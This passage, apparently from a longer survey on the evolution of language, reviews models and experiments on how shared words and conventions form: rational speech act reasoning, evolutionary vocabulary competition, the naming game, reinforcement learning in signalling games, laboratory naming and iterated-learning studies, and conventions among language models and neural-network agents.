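When α is 1, utterances have zero cost, and all situations are equally likely, the rational speech act model gets its probabilities by dividing by row and column totals, as the child in the 1999 model does with its tally. But the child's tally records what others have said, whereas the pragmatic listener's table contains what a speaker would say in each situation.

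For the same reason, the series ½, ¾, ⁵⁄₆ describes listeners who think one, two or more steps ahead, not the history of a convention spreading through a population, which it resembles. Nothing in the model determines how long a step takes. In an evolutionary model, a step stands for an event in the world, such as a generation growing up or a round of imitation, so researchers can ask how many steps a change takes, even if they can't yet convert the steps into years.

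A model of a single exchange can explain why Laura's "some" rules out three cheques when she has opened all the letters but not when she has opened only two. It can't explain why English speakers have the word *some*, why their neighbours use the same word or how many words a community can keep, because it assumes a shared vocabulary, as Frank and Goodman openly state. Crawford and Sobel's analysis of the hungry chick doesn't assume literal meanings, but it leaves open which language the players will use.

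Evolutionary models address those questions about whole communities. They can also show that a population may keep a poor vocabulary even when every member would gladly replace it. But the vocabulary models of Nowak and colleagues can't explain how a listener understands a remark used in a new sense, such as the driver's hint.

Some questions need both kinds of theory. If listeners regularly infer "not all" from "some", children could learn "some but not all" as the word's literal meaning, and nobody would have to make the inference. Most linguists think this hasn't happened.

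### Vocabularies and ways of reasoning in competition

In *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use*, Brochhagen, Franke and van Rooij (2018) asked under what conditions evolution would keep the literal meaning of "some" loose. They modelled a population in which combinations of a vocabulary and a way of using it compete.

Individuals in their model talk about three situations, in which none, some but not all, or all of a group have some property. They have three messages, each with any of six literal meanings, which makes 6³ = 216 possible vocabularies. An individual uses its vocabulary either literally or pragmatically, so there are 432 types. Literal speakers choose at random among true messages, apart from occasional mistakes. Pragmatic speakers prefer messages that a literal listener would understand, and pragmatic listeners reason about literal speakers. In effect, the model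 of a single exchange supplies the payoffs for the evolutionary model.

If only the two situations with "some" and "all" are considered, and speakers hardly ever make a mistake, the rate of successful communication between two individuals of the same type is as follows:

| Meaning of "some" | Use | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some, perhaps all | Literal | 63% |
| Some, perhaps all | Pragmatic | 83% |
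| Some but not all | Literal | Nearly 100% |

Pragmatic reasoning makes up for much, but not all, of the looseness. The listener expects a literal speaker, who would say "some" half the time when "all" is true, so the listener takes "some" to mean "not all" with a probability of only two-thirds.

The types spread according to the replicator-mutator equation. A learner observes a few of a teacher's messages, each with the situation it described, and works out the probability that each of the 432 types produced them. Learners also expect simple meanings. Brochhagen and colleagues measured simplicity by the length of the shortest formula that expresses a meaning, which gives "all" a complexity of 3, "some" 4 and "some but not all" 8. Under their rule for converting complexity into probability, learners initially consider a vocabulary in which "some" is compatible with "all" ⁷⁄₃ times as probable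 as an otherwise identical one in which it means "some but not all".

They ran 1,000 populations from random starting points for 50 generations:

- With selection for communication but no learning errors, the most common type had the precise "some" in 913 populations, split about equally between literal and pragmatic users. Pragmatic users of a loose "some" came first in only 11.
- With learning but no selection, a type with a loose "some" and pragmatic use was the most common in every population. But there are six such types, which attach the three meanings to different messages, and all six remained about equally common. People with different versions would misunderstand one another.
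- With both, one of these six types could come to dominate.

In the second and third cases, the loose meaning wins because learners can't observe meanings. A pragmatic speaker with a loose "some" and a speaker with a precise one say almost the same things, so the outcome depends on the learner's initial preference for simplicity. The strength of this effect depends on how the learner chooses a type. A learner who adopts each type with a probability equal to its plausibility chooses the loose vocabulary ⁷⁄₃ times as often as the precise one when the evidence fits both equally. Brochhagen and colleagues' results come mostly from learners who strongly favour the most plausible type. At the setting they used for the learning-only runs, the ratio becomes (⁷⁄₃)⁵, or about 69, which easily outweighs the precise meaning's small advantage in communication. Selection is still needed to make the population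 settle on a single set of words.

The result therefore depends on how learners measure simplicity. Brochhagen and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of basic concepts could make a complicated meaning one of the simplest. They also assume that pragmatic reasoning exists from the start and takes no effort, although experiments suggest that inferring "not all" takes people some extra effort. If the model included that effort, the precise meaning might prevail for words that people use often. Brochhagen and colleagues suggest testing whether frequent implicatures are more likely to become literal meanings.

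They also discuss a rival explanation, that a loose "some" is useful to speakers who don't know whether "all" is true. This fits the experiments with Laura's letters, but it doesn't explain why English lacks a second short word meaning "some but not all" for speakers who do know. A preference for simple meanings could be the reason.

Here too, a step may be a generation or a round of imitation, so the 50 steps have no fixed length in years, and the learners may be children or adults. In *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents*, Smith, Goodman and Frank (2013) note that children use pragmatic inferences to learn what words literally mean, and that adults invent new terms during a conversation.

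## Since the 1990s: conventions that form within a lifetime

No earlier generation had passed down a word for unwanted bulk email, but millions of adults came to call it *spam*. In the 1999 simulations of Nowak and colleagues, each person learns a vocabulary once, and a shared vocabulary emerges as new learners replace old ones. Since the 1990s other researchers have asked whether people living at the same time can agree on words just by talking to one another.

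### The naming game

In 1995 the artificial intelligence researcher Luc Steels proposed the naming game, in which a population builds its vocabulary through conversation. Castellano and colleagues point out that good strategies in models of this kind lead to better communication but not to more offspring. In 2006 Baronchelli, Felici, Steels and colleagues reduced the game to a minimal version in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*.

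In this version, a group of N people has to name one object. Each person keeps a list of words for it, and all the lists start out empty. Two random people meet, and one of them speaks:

1. The speaker says a random word from their own list, or invents one if the list is empty.
2. If the listener's list contains the word, both people cross out all their other words.
3. If it doesn't, the listener adds the word. (The speaker can point at the object, so the listener always learns what the word meant.)

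Suppose Ada's list contains *spam* and *junk*, and Ben's contains *junk* and *bulk*. If Ada says *junk*, both keep only *junk*. If she says *spam*, Ben adds it to his list.

About half the group invents a word, because half of all people speak rather than listen in their first conversation. The words then spread, the lists grow, and most conversations fail. Once the lists are long enough to overlap, more conversations succeed, and a single word soon takes over.

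A rough calculation shows when the lists stop growing. If each person knows k of the N/2 words, the listener knows the speaker's word with a probability of about 2k/N. A successful conversation removes nearly 2k words from the two lists combined, and a failed one adds one word. Gains and losses balance when 4k²/N is about 1, so k is about ½√N. In a group of 10,000, each person then knows some 50 words for the same object. Because a conversation rarely adds more than one word, reaching this point takes at least ½N√N conversations. Each conversation involves two people, so that is at least √N per person, or 100 in this group.

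In the simulations of Baronchelli and colleagues, the number of conversations until the lists were longest and the number until everybody agreed both grew as N√N, where N is the size of the group. A group 100 times larger therefore needs ten times as many conversations per person. In the 1999 model with random copying, the number of generations grew in proportion to the population.

A whole vocabulary takes longer, because the group has to settle each object's name separately. For 1,000 objects, 10,000 people who mix freely need at least 100,000 conversations each to reach the point where the lists of names are longest. At 100 conversations a day, that takes about three years. Full agreement probably takes a few times as long, which is still within a lifetime.

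Castellano and colleagues also give equations for a contest between two words. Let a be the share of people who know only *spam*, b the share who know only *junk*, and c the share who know both. If one unit of time contains two conversations per person, then

da/dt = −ab + c² + ac and db/dt = −ab + c² + bc.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d(a − b)/dt = c(a − b), so the majority's lead grows as long as anybody knows both words. If 60 per cent of people start with *spam* and 40 per cent with *junk*, about 98 per cent know only *spam* after 24 conversations each. From the same split, the replicator equation took four generations to produce a similar majority. In a finite group the minority's word can win by chance, but that becomes less likely as the group grows.

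Baronchelli and colleagues proved that the group always reaches agreement eventually, because there is always some chance that one person will say the same word twice to everybody else. But in a variant that Castellano and colleagues describe, people sometimes keep their other words after a success. If they do so too often, several words survive indefinitely.

The minimal game also assumes that no two people ever invent the same word for different objects. This rules out homonyms, which trapped many populations in the 1999 simulations. The game shows how quickly a group can eliminate synonyms, but not whether the group will end up with a separate word for every object.

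### Learning from success

Lewis's signalling game allows homonyms. *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) examines what happens when one speaker and one listener play it repeatedly and each tends to repeat whatever has worked. Psychologists call this reinforcement learning.

Suppose the speaker has an urn for leopards and an urn for eagles, each containing one ball marked "bark" and one marked "cough". The listener has an urn for barks and an urn for coughs, each containing one ball marked "leopard" and one marked "eagle". When the speaker sees a leopard, it draws a ball from the leopard urn and makes the call marked on it. The listener draws a ball from the urn for that call and acts on it. If the listener is right, both put their balls back and each adds another of the same kind. Otherwise they only put the balls back.

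At first the listener is right half the time. Suppose the first success is a bark for a leopard. The chance of success with the next leopard is then ⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ½, or 61 per cent. With the next eagle it falls to 42 per cent, because the listener is now more likely to take a bark to mean a leopard. The average has risen only from 50 to 51 per cent, but the imbalance makes further successes with the same code more likely.

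This process resembles evolution in two populations, one of speakers and one of listeners, except that the payoff strengthens a habit instead of increasing the number of offspring. Skyrms reports a proof that with two equally common objects and two signals, the pair always ends up with a perfect code. According to *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011), the players need only a good memory for their own experience and a wish for a better payoff.

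With more objects, the pair can get stuck. Barrett (2006) ran the process for a million rounds at a time in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*.

| Objects | Signals | Runs that fell short of a perfect code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 10% |
| 3 | 4 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 22% |
| 4 | 5 | 3% |
| 8 | 8 | 59% |

In the failed runs with three objects and three signals, two signals stood for one object and the third signal stood for the other two objects. Pawlowitsch's neutrally stable languages include this code, in which speakers bark or cough for leopards and whistle for both eagles and snakes. So two people who learn from each other can fall into the same trap without any births or deaths.

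An extra signal helps because it can fill a gap in the code, although the pair usually ends up with synonyms. Learning from failures also helps, if the penalty is small. With four objects, the share of successful runs rose from 78 to 99 per cent when players removed one ball after each failure, but fell to 76 per cent when they removed two, because the penalties also disrupted good habits. Unequal frequencies are a bigger obstacle. With three objects, one of which appeared 80 per cent of the time, none of 100 runs produced a perfect code. In 37 of them the listener was right only 80 per cent of the time, no better than always guessing the common object.

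Reinforcement is slower than the naming game, because after a failure the listener doesn't find out what the speaker meant. With four objects, 5 per cent of Barrett's pairs were right at least 80 per cent of the time over 1,000 rounds, compared with 68 per cent over 10,000 rounds. At 100 rounds a day, 10,000 rounds take a little over three months.

In large groups, strong habits can also prevent agreement. Lipowska and Lipowski (2018), in *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, simulated up to 125,000 agents that reinforced a word whenever they said or heard it. An agent that had reinforced one word twice as often as another was four times as likely to choose it. When any agent could talk to any other, the whole population settled on one word. When agents on a grid talked only to their neighbours, regions with different words formed and then stopped changing,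 because one more conversation barely affected agents that had already had thousands.

Replacing a few agents with newcomers, who had no habits yet, made the population start changing again. A population can therefore reach agreement without generations, but turnover can help when its older members have fixed habits.

### Groups that agree on a name

Centola and Baronchelli (2015) tested the naming game with people in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*. They recruited 510 participants online and showed each group a picture of a face. In every round, the software paired up the participants, and both partners had 20 seconds to type a name for the face. Each gained 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't, though nobody's balance could fall below zero. Participants then saw the name their partner had typed and moved on to another partner. They didn't know the size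 of the group and earned nothing for agreement across it.

In groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, a single name had spread to more than 60 per cent of participants by round 12 and to everyone between rounds 20 and 22. At 20 seconds per round, this took less than eight minutes.

Other groups of 24 had the same task, but each participant could meet only four others, either their neighbours on a ring or a random set. In some of the ring groups, names matched in half of all pairings as early as round 4. But after 25 rounds the success rate was still below 75 per cent, and different parts of the group used different names. In groups of 24 and 48, the most popular name reached about 30 per cent of participants on the rings and 33 per cent in the random networks, compared with 96 per cent in the mixed groups.

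The naming game accounts for this difference. On a ring, the number of rounds needed for agreement grows with the square of the group's size, because a name can spread only from neighbour to neighbour. For random networks, the model predicts eventual agreement about as fast as in mixed groups, so 25 rounds may have been too few. A shared name also emerged in one trial with 96 people who could all meet one another, on a time scale similar to that of the groups of 24. The model predicts that four times as many people need twice as many rounds, which a single trial can't test.

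The groups didn't agree merely because some names are popular. In every trial where participants could type any name, they suggested more names than there were participants. Centola and Baronchelli also ran trials in which participants chose from ten common names, listed in a different random order for each person, and got the same results.

Agreeing on a name for one face is a much smaller task than building a vocabulary. The participants already knew hundreds of names and understood that others were trying to match theirs. But they agreed quickly without a leader, a vote or a view of the whole group.

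### Chains of learners

A second kind of experiment keeps generations but makes them very short. One person learns a small artificial language and reproduces it from memory, and the next person learns from that reproduction. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* explains that researchers brought such chains into the laboratory because simulations had left two questions open. Languages adapt to become easier to learn in simulations, but researchers did not know whether real people have the biases built into the simulated learners, or whether the process would happen on a sensible time scale.

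Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) ran the best-known chains in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*. According to National Geographic's *Language evolution witnessed in lab experiments*, 80 volunteers learned an "alien language", and within ten steps the languages had become more structured and easier to learn, although nobody had set out to improve them. Kirby and colleagues attribute the structure purely to the language being passed on.

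Structure survives this process because it is easier to learn than a list of unrelated names. Suppose a language has names for nine fruits, in three colours and three shapes. If the names are random, a learner has to memorise all nine, and any the learner forgets are lost. If the first syllable gives the colour and the second the shape, the learner needs only six syllables and can name a red square fruit without ever having seen one. Learners are more likely to preserve such a pattern, even if it first appears by accident.

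Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen explained combined signals by the advantage they give in communication. The chains suggest that combinations can also spread because they are easier to learn. But ease of learning alone can't explain a useful language, since one word for all nine fruits would be even easier to learn. According to *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), Kirby and other colleagues argued in 2015 that a language becomes structured only if its users also need to tell things apart. The volunteers also already spoke a language full of combinations and may have been looking for patterns.

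Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) reduced the influence of these habits in *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*. Their participants thought they were in a memory test. According to *The language faculty that wasn't*, each saw 15 strings of consonants several times and then had to recall them. The researchers swapped the letters consistently before giving the recalled strings to the next person in each ten-person chain, so that keyboard patterns or accidental acronyms couldn't build up. The strings had almost no shared patterns at the start but came to consist of reusable pieces, as sentences do. Cornish and colleagues attribute this to the way people remember sequences in chunks. The strings had no meanings, so the payoff for communication played no part.

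### Partners who talk repeatedly

Two people can form a convention in a single conversation. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s with a game in which one partner repeatedly describes the same set of pictures and the other has to pick out the right one each time. In everyday life, someone might first direct a visitor to "the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" and on the next visit just say "the patio".

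In 2020 Robert Hawkins and colleagues collected a large set of such games with tangrams, abstract figures that are made of simple shapes and have no standard names. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) summarise the findings in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. As partners kept playing, their descriptions became shorter, and the meanings became more stable within each pair but more different between pairs.

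Pairs form conventions of this kind quickly, but only the two partners share them. A community comes to share one only if people use it with new partners, as they did in the mixed groups that named a face.

Vaduguru and colleagues also tested what makes descriptions shorter, by training AI models to describe pictures to a simulated listener. In 20-round games with human listeners and ordinary photographs, a model rewarded for both correct guesses and short messages shortened its messages by 41 per cent while the listeners' success increased. A model rewarded only for correct guesses used messages that became 7 per cent longer, and one rewarded only for brevity was hard to understand. The speaker in the rational speech act model also weighs success against effort, but that model leaves out the memory of earlier rounds that lets partners use ever shorter descriptions.

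### Artificial agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found in 2025 that populations of large language models, which are trained on human text, also develop shared names without central coordination. Talebirad and colleagues had two such models play Lewis's game with eight objects and no agreed signals. In each of 200 rounds, the listener had to pick the correct object from four, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. When each model could keep private notes and there were 25 possible messages, they were right 87 per cent of the time. Having only eight messages, one per object, was fragile, and spare signals helped the models as they had helped Barrett's pairs.

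These models already know human languages, so their conventions are poor evidence about how language began. Neural networks that start without any words are a closer comparison. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to communicate about photographs of faces. A speaker sees ten photographs and sends one of 100 symbols, and the listener has to find the photograph the speaker means.

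They compared two populations of ten agents. In one, half the agents only spoke and the other half only listened. In the other, every agent did both, and listeners also learned to use the symbols they heard. Training continued until each population succeeded in 95 per cent of its conversations.

| | Fixed roles | Every agent speaks and listens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations needed to reach 95% success | about 20 million | about 500,000 |
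| Chance that two agents use the same symbol for the same scene | 16% | 74% |

Agents can therefore communicate well without a shared language. A listener can learn that five symbols from five speakers mean the same thing, and speakers who never listen have no reason to adopt each other's symbols. Once agents alternate roles, they can use the symbols they have learned to understand. Imitation alone was not enough to produce a shared language. When listeners with fixed roles also practised the symbols they heard, agreement rose only from 14 to 19 per cent after two million conversations.

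The result matches Hurford's finding that a vocabulary lasts best when learners use the same links for speaking and listening. Toquebiau and colleagues also found that a newcomer learns a widely shared language faster. In a simpler game about colours, a new listener needed about 10,000 conversations to understand a population whose agents had not imitated one another, and fewer than 5,000 when imitation had been strongest.

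### What generations still explain

These studies weaken any claim that a population needs many generations to agree on words. Solan and colleagues' simulations took about 2,000 generations to reach a single language by random copying, but they assume that people learn once and never adjust to one another. When people keep adjusting, a group of 24 can agree in minutes, and in a model of larger groups, agreeing on a vocabulary of 1,000 words takes a few years. The generational models are more plausible as accounts of early vocabularies if each step represents a round of talking and copying instead of a lifetime.

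Nowak and colleagues' results about which languages are stable are less affected, because a pair of learners and an evolving population can get stuck in the same imperfect codes. The limits on what children can learn still apply. Adults may invent and agree on a word within days, but it lasts only if later generations learn it.

The experiments provide less evidence about where the ability to form conventions came from. Participants already had human brains and years of practice in conversation. They knew that a sound or a string of letters can stand for a thing, and they expected their partners to cooperate. Programmers give simulated agents equivalent abilities. In the naming game, for instance, agents can store any number of words, recognise a word they have heard before and understand what a speaker points to. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024)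 notes that experiments with people also cannot reproduce very large populations or long evolutionary time.

Toquebiau and colleagues show that neural-network agents who speak, listen and imitate end up with a shared language, but the researchers chose those traits. To explain why such learners became common among our ancestors, a model needs different kinds of learners, and the differences must affect their survival or reproduction. Hurford's contest between Imitators, Calculators and Saussureans and the competition between universal grammars that Mitchener and Nowak studied both meet these requirements. In these models, speakers can settle on a vocabulary within a few years, while the ability to learn one changes over many generations.
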